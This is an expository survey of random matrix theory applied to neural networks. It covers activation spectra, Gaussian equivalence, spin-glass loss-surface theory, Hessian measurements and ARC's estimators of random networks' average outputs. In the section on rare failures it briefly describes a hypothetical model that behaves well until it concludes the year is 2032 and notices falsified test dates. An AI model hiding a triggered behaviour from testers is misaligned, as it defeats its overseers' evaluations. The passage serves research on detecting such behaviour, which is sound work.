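Over Gaussian inputs, the straight line that best fits f has a slope of magnitude √ζ. So ζ measures the linear part of f, η measures all of f, and η − ζ measures the nonlinear part. The constants η and ζ are equal only if f is linear.

The theorem also requires f to average zero over Gaussian inputs. Otherwise, the matrix has one very large eigenvalue, about 160 for a ReLU layer with 1,000 neurons, while the rest stay below about 2 if n₀, n₁ and m are equal. Subtracting the function's average, 0.399 for the ReLU or 0.798 for the absolute value, removes the large eigenvalue. The table gives the constants for three functions. Its last two columns assume equal n₀, n₁ and m, and are scaled so that the mean eigenvalue is 1.

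| f | η | ζ | Variance of the eigenvalues | Upper edge of the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.75 |
| centred ReLU | 0.341 | 0.25 | 1.54 | 5.77 |
| centred absolute value | 0.363 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

For a linear activation function, the quartic term vanishes, leaving the cubic equation for a product of two Gaussian matrices. For the absolute value, whose slopes of 1 and −1 cancel on average, the equation reduces to the quadratic for the Marchenko–Pastur law.

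The entries of Y still depend on one another when ζ is zero. Suppose 1,000 neurons receive 1,000 data points with 100 coordinates each. WX has rank 100, so 900 of its singular values are zero. Applying the centred absolute value to each entry gives a matrix Y whose spectrum is close to that of a matrix with a million independent entries, although W and X together contain only 200,000 numbers. This case provably shows that a matrix can match the Marchenko–Pastur law without having independent entries, as warned earlier.

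Pennington and Worah describe ζ as a crude measure of how odd a function is, in the sense that f(−x) = −f(x). Every even function has ζ = 0, but so does the odd function x³ − 3x.

η and ζ determine the bulk but not the outliers. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (2022) adds a third constant for the largest eigenvalues. As a share of η, it is greatest when f is a multiple of x² − 1.

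### Later proofs

Pennington and Worah's original derivation had gaps. One reviewer of their conference submission asked why they called a statement a lemma while admitting they lacked a proof. Benigni and Péché (2019) proved the result with the moment method in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*. Their proof allows weights and data from any centred distribution with thin enough tails, so the spectrum does not depend on the shape of the distribution within this class.

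In *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, Piccolo and Schröder (2021) obtained the same quartic without counting walks. They treated Y as a matrix with correlated entries and derived an equation for its resolvent, which also let them include random biases.

Benigni and Péché assume that f is analytic, and Piccolo and Schröder assume that it is smooth. Both conditions exclude the ReLU and the absolute value, which have a kink at zero. Pennington and Worah's evidence for those two functions is numerical. They simulated a family of functions made of two straight pieces that includes both, and the measured densities approached the prediction as the width grew.

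### Memorizing random data

The spectrum determines how well a layer of random features can memorize. In Pennington and Worah's test, W stays random and training changes only the output layer, by least squares with a penalty γ on the squared output weights. The inputs and targets are independent random numbers, so the network can fit the examples only by memorizing them. If the targets have variance 1, the expected training error is the average of

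(γ / (λ + γ))²

over the m eigenvalues of YᵀY/m. The network fits directions with λ far above γ almost perfectly, and directions with λ far below γ hardly at all.

If there are m neurons, m data points and m/2 input coordinates, a linear network's activations span only half of the m directions, so at least half of the error remains however small the penalty is. With any nonlinear f, the activations span all m directions, which allows a perfect fit when there is no penalty. But if f is nearly linear, the eigenvalues in the added directions are tiny, and even a small penalty cancels their effect.

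For each simulation, Pennington and Worah drew a random function f with a chosen ratio η/ζ. The training errors still fell on the predicted curves, which is good evidence that no other property of f matters. Pennington and Worah concluded that functions with a large η/ζ have more capacity to memorize.

The comparison is slightly biased towards such functions because it fixes ζ at 1, so a larger ratio also means larger activations, which by themselves weaken the penalty. However, the advantage remains if we rescale every function to η = 1. With γ = 0.1 and the sizes above, the theory gives a training error of 0.52 for the linear function, 0.23 for the ReLU and 0.16 for the absolute value. Training error measures only the capacity to fit the training data, not how well the network predicts new examples.

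### Would activations with ζ = 0 train better?

If ζ = 0, η = 1 and the layer has as many neurons as inputs, YYᵀ/m has the same limiting spectrum as XXᵀ/m, so the nonlinear layer preserves the limiting distribution of the data's singular values. Pennington and Worah conjectured that further layers also preserve it. In simulations of ten layers, increasing the width made the final density approach the one-layer prediction only when ζ was zero, though small nonzero values of ζ distorted it little. Benigni and Péché proved the conjecture for any fixed number of layers when f is a bounded analytic function, such as a centred cosine. Piccolo and Schröder showed that with random biases, no activation function preserves the spectrum from layer to layer.

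Pennington and Worah suggested that functions with ζ = 0 might train better, at least early on, because very uneven singular values tend to slow learning. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations to variance one across a batch of examples, controls the average eigenvalue but not the spread, while a function with ζ = 0 would preserve the whole eigenvalue density. A conference reviewer asked for references showing that evening out the singular values speeds up training.

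Pennington and Worah did not train networks to test the hypothesis, but left that test to future work. The later theorems do not test it either, because they describe networks before training.

The experiments by Massucco and colleagues described earlier provide some indirect evidence. Their exactly isometric networks, which start out as absolute-value networks with orthogonal weights, did well with 5 layers but much worse with 200. A function with ζ = 0 can therefore train well in a shallow network but may not in a deep one. The experiment does not isolate the effect of ζ, because the comparison networks differed in other ways too.

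### Keeping the data fixed

The assumption that the data are random hides another weakness of the hypothesis. Real inputs resemble one another in ways that matter for the task, so *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (Louart, Liao and Couillet, 2018) keeps the data X fixed and draws only the weights at random.

Each neuron has its own weights, so the rows of Y are independent, but the entries within a row are not. Louart and colleagues therefore used concentration of measure instead of relying on independent entries. Concentration of measure means that a smooth enough function of many independent Gaussian numbers is rarely far from its average. Their analysis centers on the kernel matrix Φ, whose entry for data points a and b is the average of f(w·xₐ)f(w·x_b) over random weights w.

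Their argument is another version of the resolvent method. Let y be one neuron's activations on the m data points, and let Q₋ be the resolvent (YᵀY/m + γI)⁻¹ computed without that neuron. Putting the neuron back changes the resolvent by an amount that depends on y and the single number yᵀQ₋y/m. By concentration, this number is almost the same for every neuron. Calling it δ, they obtained

Q̄ = ((n₁/m) · Φ/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹,  δ = tr(ΦQ̄)/m,

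where Q̄ approximates the average resolvent. These two equations determine δ, and from it the spectrum and the training error. The nonlinearity enters only through Φ.

Louart and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten sevens and nines from MNIST, with 512 random neurons and 1,024 training images. The predicted training errors matched the simulated ones over a wide range of penalties and were 100 to 500 times faster to compute. This supports the formula more strongly than a simulation with Gaussian data would, because the images have structure, which the theorem allows for.

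The kernel also shows what information a function with ζ = 0 discards. For two inputs with correlation 0.1, a centred ReLU layer produces activations with correlation about 0.076, while a centred absolute-value layer, which has ζ = 0, reduces it to about 0.009. Weak similarities between inputs therefore almost vanish after one absolute-value layer, which helps with memorizing unrelated examples but hurts if the task depends on those similarities. An even function without biases also gives identical activations for x and −x, so the network cannot distinguish them.

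Other tasks require the even part of f. Louart and colleagues considered two classes of Gaussian data that have the same mean and total variance and differ only in how the variance is distributed over the coordinates. In this theory, the ReLU, the absolute value and the cosine can separate the classes, but the other five functions they tabulated cannot, including the error function, which is shaped much like tanh.

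The distribution of the weights can also matter. With a quadratic f, the network failed at this task when every weight was +1 or −1, but succeeded to some degree with Gaussian weights. A neuron's average response can differ between the two classes only if its squared weights are larger on some coordinates than on others, and the squares of ±1 are all equal. The network did much better with heavy-tailed weights, whose squares vary more, than with Gaussian ones. Benigni and Péché's universality therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, because data with independent, identically distributed entries have no such differences between coordinates.

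*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) extends the theory to several layers for inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The limiting spectrum comes from applying a generalization of the Marchenko–Pastur law once per layer, and it agreed with spectra measured on CIFAR-10 images.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with noise

A result by Sandrine Péché explains why only η and ζ appear. As Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, state it, f(WX) has the same limiting spectrum as

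√ζ · WX + √(η − ζ) · N,

where W and X are Gaussian and N is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, unrelated to either. For the centred ReLU, this is 0.5·WX + 0.30·N. For the centred absolute value, it is just 0.60·N, which is why the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. WX completely determines what remains of f(WX) after subtracting the linear part, yet this remainder affects the spectrum exactly as fresh noise would.

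Dabo and Male found that a similar decomposition holds for odd polynomials when the variances of the weights and data differ from entry to entry. The strengths of the linear part and the noise then also vary between entries.

Gaussian equivalence extends this idea from spectra to training. It predicts that replacing the random features with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances will not change the training and test errors. Theorists have proved this for many loss functions when the numbers of samples, neurons and input coordinates all grow in proportion.

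Many papers also use the equivalence where nobody has proved it. For example, *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that covers a network's derivatives as well as its outputs. The paper relies partly on numerical evidence for this version and checks the resulting predictions against simulations.

### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

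Wen, Hu and colleagues showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (December 2025) that the replacement can give wrong answers when the numbers of samples and neurons grow as the square of the input dimension n₀. A quadratic function of n₀ variables has about n₀²/2 coefficients, which the network can learn from about n₀² samples. If the number of samples is only proportional to n₀, the network cannot learn them, and the quadratic part of its features acts as noise.

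Suppose the target depends on the input only through its component g along one direction. The trained network's output can then include a multiple of g² − 1, which is positive only 32% of the time. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time, so substituting it for g² − 1 can change how many examples the network classifies correctly. The problem disappears if the target has random quadratic coefficients across all pairs of coordinates, because a sum of so many small terms is nearly Gaussian.

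Wen and colleagues compared a random target with one that depends on a single direction, using ReLU features, 50 input coordinates and 1,250 samples. They chose the targets so that the Gaussian model made identical predictions for both. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, and measured either squared error or the share of wrong classifications. The predictions were correct in all four combinations for the random target, but for the single-direction target they were correct only when both training and testing used squared error. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches by design.

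The corrected model leaves g and g² − 1, the terms for the important direction, unchanged and replaces only the rest of the features with Gaussian variables. If the target depends on s directions, the model has s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms, few enough that the usual Gaussian methods can still be used. Wen and colleagues proved that this model gives the right training error in the limit, and the right test error under further conditions. In simulated classification problems, it correctly predicted the number of neurons at which a network can first fit all its training labels, while the ordinary Gaussian model did not.

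The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation function, and a linear part that shrinks as the dimension grows. It does not cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU is not a polynomial and its linear part has a fixed slope of 0.5. The evidence that the repair works for them comes from simulations.

Real data sets may not clearly belong to either regime. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the number of images is about 77 times the input dimension but only about a tenth of its square. Many of those pixels are nearly redundant, which makes the effective dimension smaller and the quadratic regime more relevant.

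## Do random matrices describe the loss surface?

Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. It could get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small step raises the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. The small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s had a reputation for unreliable training, but larger networks reached about the same performance from different random starts. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this with random matrix theory.

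### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

A ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, so the output of a ReLU network without biases is a sum over paths from an input to the output:

Y = q · Σ X · A · w⁽¹⁾w⁽²⁾…w⁽ᴴ⁾.

Here X is the input at the start of the path, A is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise, the w's are the weights along the path, H is the number of weight layers and q is a constant. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and one output has three weight layers (H = 3), 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths.

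Choromanska and colleagues simplified this sum with five assumptions:

- Each path has its own independent Gaussian input. In the example, 250,000 independent numbers replace 100 inputs.
- Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs.
- The network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths. In the example, Λ is 63.
- Every ordered product of H distinct weights occurs equally often.
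- The squares of the distinct weights have a fixed average, so the weights lie on a sphere.

They supported the third assumption with evidence that large networks contain many redundant weights. For example, restricting a network's weights to three possible values reduced its accuracy on part of MNIST by less than 2.5%.

The labels then drop out of the loss. For the absolute error, Choromanska and colleagues set each label to plus or minus the largest possible output, which makes the error a constant plus or minus a multiple of Y. The sign doesn't matter because Y is equally likely to be positive or negative. Apart from constants, the loss becomes

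L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁,…,i_H) · w(i₁)⋯w(i_H),

where the sum runs over all choices of H indices from 1 to Λ. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet whose spins interact with random strengths. The weights play the role of the spins.

### Why the minima lie in a narrow band

At a critical point, the gradient is zero. The point is a local minimum if all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative, because the loss then rises in some directions and falls in others.

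In the spin glass, we can work out the Hessian's spectrum from the loss alone. At a point where the loss is uΛ, the curvatures along the sphere are the eigenvalues of

M − Hu · I,

where M is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Its semicircle runs from −2√(H(H−1)) to 2√(H(H−1)), whatever u is. The term −Hu comes from the constraint that keeps the weights on the sphere. A lower loss therefore moves the whole semicircle upwards, and the semicircle clears zero when u falls below

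−E∞ = −2√((H−1)/H).

For H = 3, half of the eigenvalues are negative at u = 0 and about 14% at u = −1. Below u = −1.633, all eigenvalues in the bulk are positive. Choromanska and colleagues call this threshold the energy barrier. A theorem by Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý implies that in a large spin glass, all local minima almost certainly lie below the barrier. The formulas give a global minimum of about u = −1.657, so every local minimum is within about 1.5% of the best possible loss. This range is wider for deeper networks, at about 11% for H = 10.

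The critical points in the band are also layered by their number of downhill directions. Below the barrier, a saddle with one downhill direction requires one eigenvalue to lie below zero, outside the bulk, which is exponentially unlikely in Λ. Each further downhill direction requires another such eigenvalue. Near the global minimum there are too few critical points for even one saddle to occur, so all of them are minima. Saddles with one downhill direction appear slightly higher up, then saddles with two, and so on.

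Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent ends in this band. They also argued that finding the global minimum takes exponentially long and is not worth the effort, because that minimum often overfits.

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" reports an experiment with 1,000 networks at each of five widths, trained on shrunken MNIST images. As the width grew from 25 to 500 neurons, the final test losses became less spread out, even after rescaling. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so small differences in training loss mattered less for test loss. These results fit the conjecture but hardly test the predicted band of local minima above the global minimum. The networks had only one hidden layer, which corresponds to a spin glass with H = 2, and that spin glass has no local minima other than two equivalent global ones.

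### Which assumptions did the authors consider unrealistic?

Choromanska and colleagues wrote that the connection relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". A year later, in *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, reports that they singled out two of the assumptions as unrealistic. One is that whether a path is active does not depend on the input data. The other is that different paths do not share inputs.

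Kawaguchi adds that the final formula contains neither the labels nor the nonlinearity. The theory therefore predicts the same loss surface whether the labels are correct or random.

Kawaguchi keeps only the assumptions that each path is active with the same probability and that whether it is active does not depend on the inputs or weights. The conclusion is stronger than before, that under mild conditions on the data every local minimum is a global minimum. But Kawaguchi averages the output over which paths are active before computing the squared error, which turns the ReLU network into a linear one. The loss therefore has no poor local minima, but even its global minimum gives only a linear fit to the data. The proof doesn't use random matrices, because the Hessian is no longer random.

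*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the spin-glass calculation to activation functions other than the ReLU, but it still relies on strong assumptions about independence. According to Baskerville, more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and uses spin-glass-like functions as simple settings for studying gradient descent.

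### A Hessian made of two random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, started from the Hessian itself instead of simplifying the network. For a squared-error loss with N data points and errors rᵢ, the Hessian has two parts:

(1/N) Σ ∇rᵢ∇rᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σ rᵢ∇²rᵢ.

The left-hand sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. The right-hand sum, the residual matrix, can have eigenvalues of either sign and vanishes if the network fits the data perfectly. Pennington and Bahri modelled the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law and those of the residual matrix with the semicircle law. They treated the two matrices as freely independent, so that free probability gives the eigenvalue density of their sum.

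The result depends on the loss ε and on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of data points. Suppose that the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues average 1 and the semicircle has variance 2ε. If φ is close to zero, all the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues are close to 1, and the semicircle spreads them up to 2√(2ε) on either side of 1. Negative eigenvalues therefore appear only when ε exceeds 1/8, and every critical point with a loss below that is a minimum. Negative eigenvalues make up about 6% of the total at ε = 0.2 and 28% at ε = 1.

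The threshold falls to about 0.044 with four data points per weight, and to zero with as many weights as data points. At that ratio the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues extend down to zero, so any residual makes some eigenvalues of the Hessian negative. In this model, a network with more weights than data points can have local minima only at zero loss.

Just above the threshold, the share of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the excess loss, because the eigenvalue density grows as the square root of the distance from its edge. Pennington and Bahri ran simulations that supported this exponent. They also found that the loss at minima in a memorization task was close to (1 − φ)²/2, but could not explain why.

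### The spectra of trained image classifiers

In 2020, Granziol tested both theories' claims about the shape of the spectrum on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, which are convolutional networks with 16 and 110 layers. Granziol trained them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

VGG-16 has about 15.3 million weights, so its Hessian has over 200 trillion entries, too many to store. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only about as much computation as a few gradients. The Lanczos algorithm repeats this multiplication, starting from a random vector, and returns a short list of weighted values that approximate the eigenvalue density.

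Unlike a semicircle, the measured spectra had a very tall peak at zero, a lopsided bulk, and outliers on both sides. Granziol argued that the networks were far too large for these differences to be finite-size errors.

The two parts of the Hessian did not match Pennington and Bahri's model either. The rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix is at most the number of images times the number of classes, which is 5 million for CIFAR-100. At least two thirds of its eigenvalues in VGG-16 must therefore be zero. With so many zeros, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a clear gap between them and the rest. Granziol instead found a density that falls off rapidly from zero, with no gap. The spectrum of the residual matrix also had a sharp peak near zero, where the semicircle is nearly flat.

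Products of several random matrices, and random matrices with most entries set to zero, fitted the Hessian spectra much better. Both have many eigenvalues at or near zero, which could also explain why a path of low loss often connects two good solutions. But Granziol chose these models after seeing the spectra. Sparsity alone does not explain the spectra, since only about 8% of the sampled VGG-16 Hessian entries were too small to distinguish from zero.

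### How outliers undo the proof

The shape of the density is not enough to prove the band, because a spin glass has exponentially many critical points, roughly e^(cΛ) for some constant c, and even a very unlikely Hessian could occur at one of them. For independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, the chance that all but a few eigenvalues lie clearly above the semicircle's lower edge is at most about e^(−CΛ²). This is small enough to rule out exceptions because Λ² grows faster than Λ.

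As Granziol points out, this bound depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the entries follow another distribution or have unequal variances, the density may still approach a semicircle, but the general result Granziol cites guarantees only that the error shrinks like Λ^(−1/4). This guarantee is far too weak to rule out exceptions among exponentially many points.

Outlier eigenvalues can break the spin glass model's layering of critical points. In that model, a critical point below the barrier has a downhill direction only if its Hessian has a negative outlier, which is exponentially unlikely. If the Hessians of neural networks normally have negative outliers, as Granziol observed, saddles can occur at losses where the theory allows only minima.

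Granziol concludes that outliers invalidate the barrier too, which seems too strong if there are only a few of them. Adding k outliers changes the number of negative eigenvalues by at most k, so a few outliers cannot turn a saddle with thousands of downhill directions into a minimum. The mismatch in the bulk is more damaging, because the barrier's position is derived from the edge of a semicircular spectrum, which trained networks don't have.

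The failure of the proof doesn't mean that large networks have poor local minima. These networks still perform similarly when trained from different starting weights, even though the proof doesn't explain this as Choromanska and colleagues intended.

The outliers may also depend more on the task than the rest of the spectrum does. In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort (2019) reports that classifiers have exactly as many directions of high positive curvature as there are classes, and that gradients lie mostly along those directions. A simple random model of gradients and Hessians accounts for both observations, so a random model can produce outliers if it includes suitable structure.

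### Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues

Even without a semicircular density, the gaps between a Hessian's eigenvalues could follow random-matrix statistics, as those between nuclear energy levels do. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating tested this in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (2021). The Lanczos algorithm can't resolve individual eigenvalues, so they used networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. The largest of their fully connected networks had 20,060 weights.

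One of their statistics is the ratio r of each gap to the gap before it, which requires no estimate of the average gap. For a large random symmetric matrix, the density of r is close to

27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)).

The random-matrix curve puts about 1.5% of ratios below 0.1, compared with 9% for independent eigenvalues. The measured ratios followed it closely for handwritten digits, small photographs and a bicycle-rental data set with only 13 input features. The match held for training and test data, and for trained and untrained networks. It also held for the Gauss–Newton matrix of the bicycle-rental network.

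The fit required leaving out eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in size, which were 29–40% of the total in the largest network. This cut-off may be too low in some of the tests. In logistic regression on a batch of 64 digits, at most 576 of the 7,850 eigenvalues can be nonzero. Any others above the cut-off are rounding errors, and random errors in a matrix can also make its eigenvalues repel one another. This problem is less likely to affect the tests on whole data sets.

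The eigenvalue gaps are not evidence for the band, which depends on the overall density of eigenvalues. Baskerville and colleagues simulated Hessians of random functions with different correlations. The densities ranged from nearly semicircular to very different shapes, some with outliers or many zeros, but the gap ratios were indistinguishable. As explained earlier, such universal statistics are weak evidence that a matrix is random. Baskerville and colleagues recommended that models of the loss surface assume random-matrix gaps but not a particular density. A follow-up, *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2022), uses such local statistics to derive practical consequences for deep networks.

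### Hessians of large language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the measurements to language models with tens of billions of parameters. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On Wikipedia text, one of the ten values was close to zero and had almost all the spectral weight. The other nine ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000, but their combined weight corresponds to only about 50 of the 70 billion directions.

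The outliers are therefore extreme, but the shape of the bulk is unknown because the method reduced it to a single value. It could be a narrow semicircle or a spike. Granziol also used only one random starting vector per run, and could not tell whether the many flat directions are exactly flat or only nearly flat.

The large negative values are surprising, because the loss of a fully trained model should not fall steeply in any direction. They may reflect the text used for the measurement. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data, also had negative eigenvalues on a small sample of that data, but they disappeared on a larger sample. On Wikipedia text, they remained on a larger sample. A model at a minimum for one collection of text may not be at a minimum for another, and the spin-glass theory covers only critical points.

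The data also determine whether outliers appear at all. When Granziol fed random data to a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the spectrum had a peak near zero and no outliers, and in one case looked like a semicircle with a spike in it. With real news articles, the same model had a slowly decaying spectrum with outliers, and the number of outliers increased with the number of articles.

Measurement error can have a similar effect. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the product of the Hessian and a vector v from two gradients:

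Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + δv) − ∇L(θ − δv)) / 2δ.

If the step δ is too small, rounding errors dominate, and if it is too large, the curvature changes over the step. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared when δ was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01 they no longer stood out, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A poorly chosen δ can therefore make a Hessian look more random than it is. Granziol and Juarev used a step of 0.0001 for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and again found very large negative eigenvalues, though they ran only ten Lanczos steps and used passages of 64 tokens.

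They also tested a common shortcut, which ignores the Hessian entries that link different layers. In a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, this changed the product Hv by an average of 94% of its length. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same shortcut on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It treats the singular values of the weight matrices as the variables, and finds that the sizes of the Hessian's eigenvalues stay below a power-law curve. This spectrum is unlike a semicircle, but the full Hessian could have a different one if the links between layers are as strong in these variables as they were in the smaller model.

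None of these measurements can test the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, because ten Lanczos steps cannot separate billions of them.

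## Can one random network's average output be computed without running it?

Most of the results so far describe how networks behave for typical weights. A different problem is to find one random network's average output over random inputs, given its actual weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate this average from the weights, without running the network. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization.

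The networks studied are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected feedforward networks, with L hidden layers and no biases. Every layer, including the input and output, has n neurons. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, the input is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians, and the activation function is usually the ReLU.

Wu and colleagues want the quenched average, in which the weights stay fixed and only the input varies. Averaging over the weights instead would give a useless answer of zero for any input, because reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer reverses the output, and both versions are equally likely.

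For a particular network, this average is usually far from zero. Two independent Gaussian inputs are nearly perpendicular when n is large, and by the ReLU formula given earlier, four layers raise the correlation between their signals from 0 to about 0.68. The output has a mean square of 2, and about 68% of that therefore comes from the part that all inputs share. A typical output neuron has a mean of about 1.2 or −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.8 across inputs.

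The usual way to estimate the network's mean output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The mean squared error is the output variance divided by N, so making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

### Rare failures and the matching sampling principle

ARC aims to detect harmful behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates on the documents they give it, but a capable model might notice the inconsistencies. If a billion test runs never trigger the behaviour, the sampling estimate of its probability is zero, yet the behaviour could become common once 2032 arrives.

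Knowing how a system works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million.

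ARC turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It states that every network architecture has an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure, and estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same amount of time. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's mean squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output.

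An explanation could satisfy this first version by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x, and requires accurate averages over x for randomly chosen values of c, because a short explanation can't list the answer for every c.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to the rest. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs are checked and all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless there was an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1.

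Networks with independent random weights are the natural place to start because they need no explanation.

### From one layer to the next

A neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x, where w is its weight vector. Because x is Gaussian, z is exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance equal to the squared length of w. If the squared length is 2, its typical value, the neuron's mean output after the ReLU is

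√2 / √(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

A squared length of 2.2 would give a mean of 0.592. The next weight matrix acts linearly, so the mean of each z in the second layer is exactly the weighted sum of these means. For a network with one hidden layer, this sum is the exact average output.

Deeper networks need approximations because a second-layer neuron adds up n activations, which makes its z only approximately Gaussian. If z has mean 0.8 and variance 1.36, which are typical values, treating it as Gaussian gives a mean output of about 0.97 after the ReLU. If the mean of z were −0.8 instead, the mean output would be about 0.17.

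Repeating this calculation through every layer gives the simplest version of the method, mean propagation. It tracks each neuron's mean and the average variance in each layer, but ignores correlations between neurons.

### Cumulant propagation

More accurate estimates need a fuller description of the activations, which cumulants provide. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts whatever the lower orders account for. For four variables with mean zero,

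κ(X₁,X₂,X₃,X₄) = E[X₁X₂X₃X₄] − κ(X₁,X₂)κ(X₃,X₄) − κ(X₁,X₃)κ(X₂,X₄) − κ(X₁,X₄)κ(X₂,X₃).

In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Higher-order cumulants therefore act as successive corrections to a Gaussian approximation.

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries all cumulants up to some order K through the network:

1. Start with the input, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are zero.
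2. At each weight matrix, multiply every index of every cumulant by the matrix. For the covariance matrix Σ, this gives WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, use a Hermite expansion to approximate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated means.

A Hermite expansion writes the activation function as a sum of the polynomials 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on, adjusted to the mean and variance of the neuron's z. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The coefficient hₖ is the average of the function's k-th derivative. If two neurons have jointly Gaussian z's with covariance C, their activations have covariance

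h₁h₁′C + h₂h₂′C²/2 + h₃h₃′C³/6 + …

where the primes mark the second neuron's coefficients. For the ReLU, h₁ is the probability that the neuron is active.

### The problem of repeated indices

For two different neurons, the first term makes up almost all of the total. At width 256, two first-layer neurons typically have a covariance of about 0.125 in magnitude, so the first term is 0.031 and the second is 0.0006. The second term matters even less in wider networks.

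But on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, C is a neuron's own variance, which is about 2 at any width. The first term gives 0.5 for the variance of the activation, which underestimates the true value of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68, by 27%. This error does not shrink as the network widens, and it affects every neuron in the next layer.

Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated indices separately by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. At second order, they compute each neuron's mean squared activation exactly (here 1) and subtract the square of its mean activation (here 1/π).

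Repeated indices also make some higher-order cumulants unusually large. A fourth-order cumulant with paired indices, such as κ(Xᵢ,Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xⱼ), is about as large as a typical third-order one, because it involves squared weights, which cannot cancel. So if K is odd, the algorithm also tracks the sum of the paired cumulants of order K + 1. For K = 1, this sum is the layer's total variance, which is why mean propagation needs the average variance.

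In experiments, the error stopped falling with width when Wu and colleagues removed both corrections.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues proved that, with the corrections, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ for wide networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. This error is an average over random weights, so unusual networks can have larger errors.

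Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The basic algorithm matches this for any ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. A factorized version, which stores large arrays of cumulants as products of smaller ones, takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is also at most of order 1/n², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n. At ε² = 1/n², for example, sampling needs about n² runs of n² operations each, for a total of n⁴, while tracking means and covariances takes about n³.

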